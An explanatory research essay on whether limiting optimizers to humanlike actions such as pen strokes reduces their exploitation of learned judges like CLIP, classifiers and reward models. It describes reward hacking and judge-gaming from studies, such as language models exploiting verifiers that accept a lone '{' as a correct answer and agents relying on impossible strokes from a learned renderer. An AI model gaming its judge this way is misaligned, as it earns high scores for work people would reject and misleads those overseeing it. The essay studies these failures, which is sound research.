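# Does restricting an optimizer to humanlike actions reduce its exploitation of a learned judge?

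## What does it mean to exploit a judge, and what makes an action humanlike?

A learned judge is a model trained to score outputs as people would, such as how well a picture fits a caption or whether an answer to a math problem is right. An optimizer searches for outputs that raise the score, and it may be a gradient method that adjusts pixels, an evolutionary algorithm, or a language model in training. Optimizers often find outputs that score very high but mean nothing to people. One suggested remedy is to restrict them to actions a person could take, such as pen strokes.

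In one early case, limiting a program to pen strokes did not stop it from exploiting its judge. Akten and Grierson (2016), in *Collaborative creativity with Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Convolutional Neural Networks*, wrote a program that steers a pen that can turn or move forward, leaving a line. When they set the program to draw a meerkat, it produced what looks to people like random noise, but the image classifier guiding it gave "meerkat" a probability of 99.999%.

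### What the judges score

An image classifier is a neural network that turns an image into one probability for each label on a fixed list. Many of the classifiers in studies of drawing programs learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The last step of such a network, the softmax, takes a raw score $x_i$ for each label and returns

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

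so that the probabilities always sum to one. The 99.999% for "meerkat" is therefore a comparison. The raw score for meerkat far exceeds the raw scores for mongoose, hyena and the other 997 labels, and this is quite compatible with the image being unlike any photograph of anything. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, put the point in terms of what a classifier learns. It learns the probability of a label given an image, $p(y|X)$, and makes no estimate of how likely the image itself is, $p(X)$. They evolved pictures that resemble television static or abstract patterns, obtained confidences above 99% from a strong network of the day, and named the results fooling images.

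CLIP, the judge in most of the later drawing work, has no fixed list of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network maps an image to a vector and the other maps a text to a vector in the same space. For each batch of N true pairs, training raises the similarity of those pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

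$$s(T, I) = \frac{\langle f_{\text{text}}(T),\, f_{\text{image}}(I)\rangle}{\lVert f_{\text{text}}(T)\rVert \,\lVert f_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert}$$

A value of 1 would mean perfect alignment, but *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) reports that a well-matched image and caption typically score about 0.3. That leaves a lot of room for scores higher than those of real images.

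Adversarial examples show how easily an optimizer can use that room. In the classic kind, an attacker adds a change δ to a genuine image x that people hardly notice but that makes the network mislabel it. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) gives a common bound on δ, which is that no colour value may move by more than 8/255 of its range. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) reports an attack of this kind on CLIP that produced a picture almost identical to the original with a much higher score. It also reports optimizing a computer-generated picture of a dog for the caption "A photo of a cat", which raised the score but left the picture still showing a dog. A fooling image isn't tied to a genuine starting image, so it is a closer model for what a drawing program might produce.

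How meaningless such changes look depends on the judge as well as the optimizer. When Ganz and Elad adjusted an image's pixels to raise ordinary CLIP's score, the changes had no visible relation to the caption. After they fine-tuned CLIP's image network on adversarial examples, the same procedure produced changes that people could connect with the caption.

Judges of text work on the same principle. In reinforcement learning, a program (the policy) acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Where no simple rule can supply the reward, developers often use a reward model, a network trained on human feedback to predict which outputs people prefer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) identifies a weakness of such models, which is that they assign a value to any string of tokens (words or pieces of words), even one that makes no sense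 to people. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model's judgment supplies the reward. Models now also grade agents that operate computer interfaces, and *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) lists keeping those judges robust under sustained optimization as an open problem.

Inputs like the noise image also exist for language models that compare an answer with a reference solution. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested such models, including a small one fine-tuned for checking answers. That model accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of 471 mathematics problems, and the words "Thought process:" alone on 61%.

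### Exploitation and how to measure it

An optimizer exploits a judge when it reaches a high score with an output that the people the judge stands in for would rate low. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this a formal shape. They write the judge's score J for an output y as

$$J = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

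where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality that was wanted (the true reward), B collects the judge's systematic biases and ε is random error. J itself is the proxy reward, the quantity that training actually raises. Exploitation, or reward hacking as most of this literature has it, occurs when average B rises during training while average $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls. A judge that errs at random, or that overrates everything by the same amount, is a poor instrument, but no one has yet exploited it.

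Normally, B and $r_{\text{true}}$ can't be observed, so Wang and colleagues planted a known bias in a judge and tracked the average difference between the biased score and the clean one. Their clean score comes from another language model and is only a working reference for quality. In mathematics, an answer key provides a more reliable reference. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model against a weaker, frozen Gemini judge that never saw the key. The reward kept rising after the share of correct answers had begun to fall. They define hacking as any decline over training in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the key.

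Pictures have no correct score to check a judge against. A person's opinion also can't be subtracted from a cosine of 0.3, because the two aren't on the same scale. Researchers therefore use substitute measures, and the obvious one is to ask people what they see.

How often people agree with a network's label for an adversarial image depends heavily on how they are asked. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 fooling images, each with the network's label beside a random alternative. People chose the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that agreement fell to about 10% when people chose among all 48 labels (guessing gives 2%). They then ran their own test with four options per image.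 Agreement was 49.8% when the wrong options were random and 28.5% when the wrong options shared some visible feature with the image, against 25% for guessing. For example, people take a bright orange curve for a volcano until the options also include "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". A recognition rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the options, and asking people to name a picture unprompted would be a stricter test than any of these. People are also not an entirely independent standard, since Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle adversarial changes to photographs sway human judgments too.

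Another substitute is a held-out judge, a model the optimizer never had access to. If a high score reflects a quirk of one network, a different network should not reproduce it. Ganz and Elad applied this check to stroke drawings from CLIPDraw (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021), a program that adjusts curves to raise CLIP's score. Two other CLIP-type models had to pick each drawing's caption from 100 options. When the program optimized the plain score, they picked correctly for 2% and 1% of the drawings, about the rate expected from guessing. When it used augmentation, optimizing the average score over many randomly cropped or tilted copies of the drawing, they picked correctly for 31% and 70%. The check clearly detects some exploitation, but it is unsettling that the two held-out judges differed so much on the same drawings.

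Agreement between judges is less trustworthy than disagreement, because adversarial images can transfer from one network to another. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against one ImageNet network and found that a second network of different design gave the same top label to about a fifth of them. The figure was nearly two thirds for two networks that differed only in their random starting values. Dujmović and colleagues selected images on which ten networks largely agreed. Any two of the networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10% of the time. Networks that learned from the same photographs can share their mistakes. Disagreement is better evidence of exploitation, but a network trained on photographs may also reject a good sketch.

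The remaining measure compares the output's score with the scores of genuine examples. Freiberger and colleagues searched for a single image that would match the titles of ten famous paintings. Each painting scores between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title. The unrecognizable image they found by gradient descent scores 0.54 or 0.55 with each of the ten titles. A similar image, aimed at 25 ImageNet categories, outscored 99.92% of the genuine test photographs in those categories. No reasonable person would rank the images that way, so in such cases the measure is close to decisive evidence of exploitation.

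It can mislead in both directions, however. A meaningless picture may score within the ordinary range: the patterned fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues reached a median confidence of 88%, which is about what natural photographs receive, and a comparison with genuine examples would not have singled them out. A recognizable picture, on the other hand, may score above the range. White (2019), in *Shared Visual Abstractions*, made ink prints by searching over the placement, thickness and colour of strokes. A photograph of the print for "tick" drew a stronger response than all 50 genuine test photographs of ticks, and it did so from a network that had played no part in making it. Twelve students, given four words to choose from, all matched White's drawings of other categories to the right word. (*Aesthetics of Neural Network Art* (2019) describes the series as "barely-recognizable", so the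 choice of four words probably helped.)

White compares the effect to cartooning, where leaving out detail strengthens the message. By that comparison the print deserves its high score, though few people would call it a better picture of a tick than every photograph of one. It seems best to distinguish outputs that are unrecognizable from those that are recognizable but overrated. Only the unrecognizable ones are exploitation in the full sense, and a study that reports only recognition rates cannot detect overrating.

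### What "humanlike" runs together

An action primitive is the smallest move an optimizer may make, such as setting a pixel, drawing a curve, writing a token or calling a tool. A humanlike primitive is one that a person could carry out and recognize. The usual contrast is with direct pixel optimization, in which the optimizer changes the colour values of an image one by one. An image's parameterization is the set of numbers the optimizer controls and the rule that turns them into the image. Moving from pixels to strokes changes several properties of the parameterization at once, and only one of those properties relates to people.

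The most obvious difference between drawing with strokes and editing pixels is that strokes leave the optimizer fewer numbers to adjust. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A drawing of 256 curves in the style of CLIPDraw, each with three to five control points, a thickness and a colour, has fewer than 4,000. But the count can also be reduced without strokes. In one of their attacks, Freiberger and colleagues searched over 7,056 numbers, which a pretrained network then decoded into an image of 338,688 colour values. The resulting image scored 0.32 to 0.38 with the ten titles, well below the 0.54 from optimizing pixels directly, although it still matched or beat the correct painting's score for every title. Having fewer numbers to adjust may have lowered the scores, but this search also didn't use gradients, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

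Strokes also tend to make an image coarser and smoother, with outlines and flat areas in place of pixel-level texture. Again, this is possible with no human element. Nguyen and colleagues compared two ways of evolving images. One altered pixels independently. The other evolved a small function that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, which favours symmetry, repetition and smooth pattern. The smoother images fooled the ImageNet network more, reaching a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 generations, compared with 22% after 20,000 for the pixel version. This difference reflects the search method as much as the images, since blindly mutating some 200,000 separate numbers is a slow way to search. When they used gradients instead, they raised the network's confidence in pixel images to 99.99%.

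The remaining component is resemblance to what people do, which is what "humanlike" properly means. A stroke is something a person might make, and people have long experience of reading strokes as pictures. This gives some reason to think that an optimizer using strokes can make recognizable drawings, but not that it will. On a website called Picbreeder, people used smooth functions like those just described to breed images by picking the ones they preferred, and arrived at pictures that both people and networks could recognize. When the images were selected by a classifier's score instead, most of the results were unrecognizable. We also cannot credit strokes with every success in which they appear. *From Language Games to Drawing Games* (2020) attributes White's avoidance of false positives to other precautions, chiefly requiring that several independently trained networks agree and that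 the drawing hold up under changes of light and viewpoint.

An optimizer can also combine humanlike primitives in ways that no person would. A person could draw every line in the meerkat picture. Anyone can type "{", but no one would submit it as the solution to a mathematics problem. Language models write in tokens, which are about as humanlike as a primitive can be, and they still exploit their judges.

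Some restrictions limit how an optimizer combines primitive moves without limiting the moves themselves. *Deep Learning for Physicists* explains that developers who train a language model against a reward model commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the language model's outputs drift from those it gave before reinforcement learning. The penalty forbids no string, but it discourages strings that the earlier model would seldom have written. A limit on primitives instead makes some outputs impossible and doesn't penalize any arrangement of the remaining moves.

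## How does an optimizer draw with strokes instead of pixels?

A judge such as CLIP accepts images only as pixels, so an optimizer that draws with strokes needs a renderer, a program that turns a list of strokes into an image. In each round, the renderer draws the strokes, the judge scores the image, and the optimizer uses the score to change the numbers that describe the strokes. This is a form of stroke-based rendering, which *Neural Painters* (Nakano, 2019) describes as arranging brushstrokes on a canvas to meet some optimization goal.

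For most of the field, that goal has been to copy a supplied picture, as Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe of neural painting systems in *PaintCopilot*. A program that tries to minimize its pixel-by-pixel difference from a photograph has little to exploit, because zero difference means a perfect copy. The same machinery also works with a learned judge, but then how the score gets back to the strokes matters a good deal. In one case, that connection let the optimizer use strokes that no one could make.

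### What a stroke consists of

Most of these systems describe the path of a stroke as a Bézier curve, a smooth curve that depends on a few control points. For control points $P_1, \dots, P_N$, Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, give the general formula, which in slightly different notation is

$$B(t) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \binom{N-1}{n-1}\, t^{\,n-1} (1-t)^{N-n} P_n$$

where t runs from 0 at the start of the stroke to 1 at its end. With three control points this becomes

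$$B(t) = (1-t)^2 P_1 + 2t(1-t) P_2 + t^2 P_3$$

Every point on the curve is a weighted average of the control points. The curve starts at $P_1$, bends toward $P_2$, usually without passing through it, and ends at $P_3$. If the control points are (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 0), the weights halfway along are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the curve passes through (1, 1). A small change to any control point moves the curve only a little, which suits an optimizer that works by small adjustments.

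A stroke also needs a width and a colour. *StyleCLIPDraw* (2022) uses 13 numbers per stroke: eight coordinates for four control points, one value each for red, green and blue, an opacity, and a brush radius. Systems that imitate real paint often include brush pressure. Nakano uses 12 numbers per stroke, which cover three control points, a colour, a brush size, and separate pressures for the start and the end.

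The renderer lays the strokes down in order. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Stylized Neural Painting*, write each step as

$$h_{k+1} = \alpha_k s_k + (1-\alpha_k)\, h_k$$

where $h_k$ is the canvas before stroke k, $s_k$ is the stroke's colour at each pixel and $\alpha_k$ is its opacity there. A black stroke (value 0) with an opacity of 0.25 turns white paper (value 1) into a light grey of 0.75. With an opacity of 1 it hides whatever lay beneath it. An optimizer can therefore waste much of its allowance on strokes that later ones cover.

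Some systems give the optimizer far fewer numbers to adjust than StyleCLIPDraw does. *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity* (Tian and Ha, 2021) uses transparent triangles. *Learning to Draw* (Mihai and Hare, 2021) allows 20 straight black lines of fixed width. Nara and Matsui lay one or three black curves over a photograph to make a classifier mislabel it.

| What the optimizer may set | Calculation | Numbers | Where |
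|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel of a colour image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | Frans and colleagues, for comparison |
| 256 coloured curves with four control points | 256 × 13 | 3,328 | Frans and colleagues |
| 50 triangles | 50 × 10 | 500 | Tian and Ha |
| 20 black straight lines | 20 × 4 | 80 | Mihai and Hare |
| Three black curves with four control points | 3 × 4 × 2 | 24 | Nara and Matsui |

The CLIPDraw total of 3,328 is a representative one. It ranges from 2,816 to 3,840, depending on the number of control points per curve.

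An optimizer may adjust more numbers than these totals, which count only the values that define a drawing. Mihai and Hare train a neural network that outputs the 80 coordinates, so training adjusts many thousands of network weights, even though every drawing still consists of 20 lines. The restriction also weakens as the number of strokes grows. *Windfoil* (DesLauriers, 2026) fits a photograph with up to 50,000 closed shapes. Even at ten numbers per shape, that is 500,000 numbers, more than three times the number of pixel values in the table. With that many small shapes, an optimizer could presumably reproduce most of the pixel patterns that the strokes were meant to rule out.

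### Gradients through an exact renderer

A gradient method needs to calculate how a small increase in each number it controls would change the score. For pixels, it can do this directly through the judge, because the judge is a neural network and each step of its calculation has a slope. For strokes, it must also calculate slopes through the renderer, which turns the strokes into pixels. A point is either inside a stroke or outside it, and moving the stroke slightly changes this for almost no points, so the point-by-point slope is zero almost everywhere.

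Li, Lukáč and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Vector Graphics Rasterization for Editing and Learning*, solved this with anti-aliasing, the standard smoothing that keeps edges in computer graphics from looking jagged. An anti-aliased pixel takes the average colour over a small area:

$$I(x,y) = \iint_A k(u,v)\, f(x-u,\, y-v;\, \Theta)\, du\, dv$$

Here f is the colour at an exact point, Θ is all the numbers that describe the strokes, and k sets how much each part of the area A counts. Suppose a black stroke covers 30% of a white pixel, leaving it 70% white. If the stroke's edge advances by a tenth of the pixel's width, the pixel becomes 60% white. The pixel's colour now changes smoothly as the stroke moves, so the colour has a slope with respect to the stroke's position.

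Computing that slope takes some care, because the colour still jumps at the edge itself. Li and colleagues begin with Leibniz's rule for an integral whose upper limit b moves with the parameter:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \Theta} \int_0^{b(\Theta)} g(u)\, du = \int_0^{b(\Theta)} \frac{\partial g(u)}{\partial \Theta}\, du + g(b(\Theta))\, \frac{\partial b(\Theta)}{\partial \Theta}$$

The integral on the right accounts for changes in colour and opacity, and the last term accounts for the moving edge. Their program, DiffVG, applies the same idea in two dimensions by picking random points along the boundaries of the strokes. At each point it multiplies the difference between the colours just to either side by how fast the boundary moves there. Where another stroke hides the boundary, the two colours are equal, so the point contributes nothing.

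DiffVG can turn the judge's gradient for every pixel into a gradient for every control point, width and colour. CLIPDraw uses these gradients to adjust its curves. Mihai and Hare use a simpler formula for their straight lines. Each pixel darkens by $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, where d is its distance from the line and σ sets the line's thickness. This gives the line a soft edge, so gradients can pass through it.

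DiffVG provides no gradient for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to add a stroke or which of two strokes lies in front, so someone has to set the number and order of strokes beforehand. A stroke that drifts off the canvas may never return, because it no longer affects the image. Zou and colleagues describe a related failure when a program compares its drawing with a target pixel by pixel. If a stroke doesn't overlap the place where it belongs in the target, moving it slightly closer leaves the total difference unchanged. They add a penalty that grows with the distance the paint would have to travel, which restores the gradient.

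These failures matter when comparing strokes with pixels. An optimizer that gets stuck will find fewer good drawings, but it may also find fewer exploits. If stroke drawings fool a judge less often, the cause could be a weaker search, which a fair test would have to rule out.

### Gradients through a learned imitation

DiffVG draws clean geometric shapes, but painting programs with textured brushes usually don't provide gradients. Nakano therefore trained a neural network to imitate MyPaint, an open-source painting program whose strokes can vary even when the settings are the same. This network, which Nakano calls a neural painter, takes the 12 numbers described above and returns a picture of the stroke. Gradients can pass through it because it is a neural network.

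Nakano built neural painters in two ways. The first used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress pictures into short codes and restore them. A separate network then learned to turn the 12 settings into the code of the matching stroke. This painter smoothed away the dotted texture of MyPaint's larger brushes. The second used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator turned the settings directly into a stroke, and the discriminator learned to tell real pairs of settings and strokes from generated ones. The GAN's strokes were rougher and closer to MyPaint's, though still imperfect.

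Nakano then used an optimizer to adjust a neural painter's strokes directly, so as to raise image classifiers' response for one ImageNet category, such as panda. Like White, Nakano used more than one pretrained classifier at once to reduce the influence of any one network's flaws. The pandas vary greatly with the number of strokes, the neural painter and the choice of classifiers.

This is almost the right experiment, since a learned judge alone sets the goal and the optimizer can only use strokes. But Nakano reports no recognition test, no held-out judge and no pixel version for comparison. Like White's prints, the work also uses several networks, so even an excellent picture of a panda would not show what the strokes contributed.

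Nakano's work also shows that an optimizer using humanlike strokes may not draw the way a person does. In a separate experiment, an agent (here, a network that takes a picture and outputs strokes to copy it) learned to reproduce handwritten digits and photographs of faces. It used much the same sequence of strokes for every picture of a given kind. For example, an agent might draw all digits counterclockwise from the bottom up, and it usually drew an 8 as a 3 with closed loops. The score depended only on the finished picture, so training did not favour the order a person would use.

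To change this, Nakano drew one example of each digit by hand, such as a 0 drawn counterclockwise and a 1 drawn from top to bottom. The agent first learned to reproduce these strokes, with a penalty for the squared difference between its strokes and the examples. Nakano then brought back the discriminator that compares finished pictures. At this stage, the penalty can be removed or reduced on a schedule. The agent mostly kept to the human stroke order, with slight variations to fit each picture.

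Nakano's explanation is that training settles into the nearest good solution, and the examples had moved the starting point close to a human solution. The method requires a label for every picture, and it works badly on digits that people write in more than one way, such as a 7 with or without a bar. Ten examples were enough, which is encouraging, but the order probably survived because nothing in the later training worked against it. A judge that favoured another order might well undo it.

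### Strokes that the real program cannot make

Neural painters can let an optimizer make strokes that the real painting program can't. In the version of MyPaint's controls that Nakano started from, pressure and brush size each had ten levels, and a yes-or-no setting lifted the brush off the canvas. A neural network also accepts values between these settings. Even if it reproduces every valid stroke perfectly, it has no real stroke to match for a brush that is 40% lifted. When Nakano moved the lift setting gradually from 0 to 1, the stroke flickered before it disappeared.

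An agent that learns through the neural painter can come to rely on such strokes. In one of Nakano's examples, the agent used thicknesses between two brush sizes. MyPaint rounded each one to the nearest real size, so the actual drawing differed from the one the agent had trained on. The lift setting caused a worse failure. The agent quickly reached a state in which all its strokes were invisible. Small changes left them invisible, so the agent had no gradient to learn from and stopped improving. Nakano avoided both problems by removing the discrete settings.

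An optimizer that works through a learned renderer can raise its score by exploiting errors in either the renderer or the judge. Its actions are meant to be strokes that anyone could make in MyPaint, but they also include whatever the network draws for settings that MyPaint doesn't have. A simple check would be to replay the finished strokes in MyPaint and score the result with the same judge. If the score fell sharply, that would mean part of it came from the renderer's errors. Nakano shows examples of mismatched drawings but doesn't measure how much score they lose.

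Removing the discrete settings doesn't eliminate every rendering error. The VAE, for instance, smooths texture even when the settings are valid. Li and colleagues object that learned renderers often handle only a few kinds of stroke and do poorly on anything unlike their training data. Zou and colleagues found that earlier renderers confused a stroke's shape with its colour when the brush had a realistic texture, so they used separate networks for shape and colour.

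Exact renderers also have faults. The faster of DiffVG's two modes can draw false seams where shapes share an edge, and DesLauriers's renderer can leave a hole where an outline crosses itself. But these faults occur in known places and usually affect few pixels, so they give an optimizer much less to exploit than a network that will draw something for any setting.

### Reinforcement learning on the real program

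The leak disappears if the optimizer works with the real program. Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning*, did this by training an agent called SPIRAL with MyPaint's painting library. At each step the agent receives the current canvas and makes eight discrete choices: a control point, an end point, the pressure, the brush size, three colour levels, and whether to draw or just move the brush. The pressure and colour settings alone allow 80,000 combinations. A discriminator scores the canvas after 20 steps, and that score is the reward. Reinforcement learning needs only the reward, so the program doesn't have to provide slopes.

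A learned judge was important here. When the reward was the pixel distance to a target picture, SPIRAL could not learn to make reasonable copies of handwritten digits without extra rewards. Ganin and colleagues could not get that reward to work at all on Omniglot, a collection of characters from 50 alphabets. With the discriminator's score as the reward, the agent learned both tasks. Its copies of the digits were even closer to the targets in pixel distance than those of the agent trained to reduce that distance.

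SPIRAL's recognizable drawings give little evidence about whether strokes would protect a frozen judge such as CLIP from exploitation. SPIRAL's discriminator trains alongside the agent and receives the agent's drawings as examples of fakes. If the agent found a meaningless scribble that scored highly, further training would tend to lower that score.

The approach takes a lot of computation. Ganin and colleagues ran 12 training instances at once, each with 64 CPU jobs and two GPU jobs, whereas Nakano obtained comparable paintings with a neural painter on a single GPU. Training is difficult partly because one reward at the end doesn't indicate which strokes helped. In SPIRAL's paintings of faces, strokes from the second half of the sequence tended to completely cover those from the first half.

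Mellor, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL*, instead rewarded every stroke by how much it improved the discriminator's score. These improvements add up to the final score minus the blank canvas's score, so the overall goal stays the same if early and late rewards count equally. For long drawings, they got better results by giving later rewards less weight, which makes the agent greedier. Without per-stroke rewards, agents did useful work only in the last 15 to 60 steps. One agent spent the first 156 of its 199 strokes on bright marks that it later painted over. With per-stroke rewards, agents made use of up to 1,000 strokes.

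The number of strokes affected the drawings more than any other setting. With 17 strokes, some agents drew a face as a large circle, with dots for the eyes and single lines for the nose and mouth, although they had trained only on photographs. With hundreds of strokes, the faces became fairly realistic. The discriminators could always distinguish the drawings from photographs with high confidence, but their scores ranked the drawings well enough to guide learning. Mellor and colleagues describe their results as mostly qualitative and add that the simple faces also depended on careful regularization of the discriminator.

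Like Nakano's agent, these agents needed an incentive to move as people do. When they copied Omniglot characters with no penalty for starting new strokes or drawing long ones, the copies were almost perfect but the movements were unnatural. Mellor and colleagues added both penalties and tuned them by trial and error.

An agent working in the real program can still take advantage of the program's quirks. In a program that simulates wet paint, agents learned to paint hair in one or two strokes by letting each bristle leave its own strand. A person using the same program could do this too, so it seems quite different from a stroke of impossible thickness.

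### Search without gradients

An optimizer can also try changes and keep those that raise the score, without using slopes from the renderer or the judge. Akten and Grierson's pen program does this with tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. Tian and Ha adjust their triangles with an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of the whole drawing and shifts the drawing's numbers towards the variations that scored well. Such methods work with a real painting program, with yes-or-no choices, and with a judge when only its scores are available.

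Searching without gradients takes many trials, so having few numbers to adjust helps most here. Estimating every slope by nudging one number at a time takes one rendering of the original drawing and one more for each number. That is 81 renderings for 20 straight lines and 150,529 for the pixel image in the table. Li and colleagues found that DiffVG's gradients took less computation than this kind of estimate once a drawing had more than five numbers to adjust. Evolution strategies don't nudge the numbers one by one, but comparing strokes and pixels using the same gradient-free search is still likely to put the pixels at a disadvantage.

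### Methods in current use

Most recent work on drawing by optimization uses differentiable renderers, except where language models write the drawing code. *NURBS Splatting* (2026) lists uses of the renderer DiffVG that range from tracing photographs to drawing from text, but finds that DiffVG is slow and uses a lot of memory at high resolution. *Bézier Splatting for Fast and Differentiable Vector Graphics Rendering* (2025) replaces each curve with a row of soft blobs. For open curves, it renders 30 times faster than DiffVG and computes gradients 150 times faster. DesLauriers's renderer runs in a web browser and can produce sketches guided by CLIP. Kim's *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) trains groups of agents to communicate by sketching, and still has them draw straight lines with Mihai and Hare's soft-edged renderer.

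Search is still used in combination with gradient descent. *Differentiable Stroke Planning with Dual Parameterization for Efficient and High-Fidelity Painting Creation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for new strokes where its copy of a picture is worst and then refines them by gradient descent. This reduces the number of strokes by 30 to 50%. In that paper, learned renderers and reinforcement learning appear mainly among the older methods that the system outperforms. *Birth of a Painting* (2025) criticizes earlier neural painters for using only one or two colours per stroke, and tries to recover textured and smudged strokes like those in painting software.

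PaintCopilot (Wen et al.) works without a target picture. It was trained on 3,000 portraits, each with 300 to 400 ordered strokes, and predicts plausible next strokes from the canvas and the previous strokes. A renderer only limits what each stroke can be, while a model like this also makes some sequences of strokes more likely than others.

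## Why might a smaller set of actions leave less to exploit?

Suppose an optimizer has to draw a cat and can produce only four outputs: a good drawing, a poor drawing, a patch of noise, or the written word "cat". The true score is how well people think the output shows a cat, and the judge's score uses the same scale.

| Output | True score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Good drawing | 0.9 | 0.8 |
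| Poor drawing | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 0.0 | 0.95 |
| Written word | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With all four outputs available, the optimizer picks the noise, which has the highest score from the judge and a true score of zero. If a restriction removes only the noise, the optimizer picks the word, and the true score rises to only 0.2. If the restriction also removes the word, the optimizer picks the good drawing, which has a true score of 0.9. Across these three cases, the judge's score falls from 0.95 to 0.9 to 0.8.

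A restriction cannot raise the highest judge's score the optimizer can reach, because every output that remains was already available. It can raise or lower the true score. If the restriction removed the good drawing along with the noise and the word, only the poor drawing would remain, with a true score of 0.4. Removing only the poor drawing would change nothing. A restriction therefore improves the result only if it removes the outputs that the judge overrates and keeps the good ones.

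Limiting an optimizer to pen strokes might remove most of the noise, but the optimizer could still write words, as anyone with a pen can. When Frans and colleagues gave CLIPDraw the prompt "Yeti taking a selfie", letters resembling "Yeti" appeared in a corner of the drawing.

The example also assumes that the optimizer finds the highest-scoring output. Real optimizers often don't, and a restriction can make the search easier, as it probably did when Nguyen and colleagues evolved smooth patterns instead of separate pixels. A restriction may therefore raise the score an optimizer reaches, even though it cannot raise the best attainable score.

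### Hackability relative to a set of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that depends on the options available. They define a policy as a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

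$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable. In the cat example, the judge's score and the true score are hackable relative to all four outputs, because they rank the noise and the good drawing in opposite orders. They are unhackable relative to the two drawings alone, because both rank the good drawing higher.

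Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. The proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Now suppose the robot may clean only one room. The proxy still ranks the attic above the other rooms, but each room is worth the same to the owner, so the proxy no longer reverses the owner's ranking of any two options. The restriction makes the proxy unhackable, but it also reduces the maximum value to the owner from 3 to 1.

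This kind of restriction helps much less with stochastic policies, which can randomize their actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it must be equivalent on it. A reward function is trivial if all policies earn the same reward, and two are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. An open set is, roughly, one where every action probability can shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all stochastic policies contains one, so a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward is unhackable there only if both rank all policies in the same order.

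A third drawing shows why this is so demanding. Suppose the optimizer can produce the good drawing, the poor drawing, or a fair drawing with a true score of 0.6 and a judge's score of 0.7. Both scores rank the three drawings in the same order. But a policy that chooses between the good and poor drawings by coin toss averages 0.65 on both scores. The judge's score is higher for always producing the fair drawing, while the true score is higher for the coin toss. To rank policies that mix outputs in the same order, the two scores must match in the relative sizes of the gaps between outputs as well as in the order of the outputs.

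The theorem holds in any environment with finitely many situations and actions, so it still holds after a restriction removes some of the actions. It applies equally to an agent that learns probabilities for pen strokes and one that learns probabilities for pixel values. It also holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain open sets.

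The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for such a set, every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of just two policies always lie on one line, and the theorem fails in that case because any two non-trivial reward functions must rank the two policies either the same way or in opposite ways.

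This second theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists. The proof gradually changes one reward function into another that reverses the order of two policies, and along the way it reaches a function that ties two policies instead. The guaranteed proxy may therefore be little more than the true reward with one distinction missing. The theorem doesn't show that CLIP is such a proxy, however few strokes it judges.

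The standard is also strict, since one pair of policies ranked in opposite orders is enough for hackability. The example with three drawings is hackable, yet an optimizer that maximizes the judge's score would pick the good drawing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability doesn't show whether the policy an optimizer finds does good or harm. Skalse and colleagues largely agree. They call their definition arguably too strict and add that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

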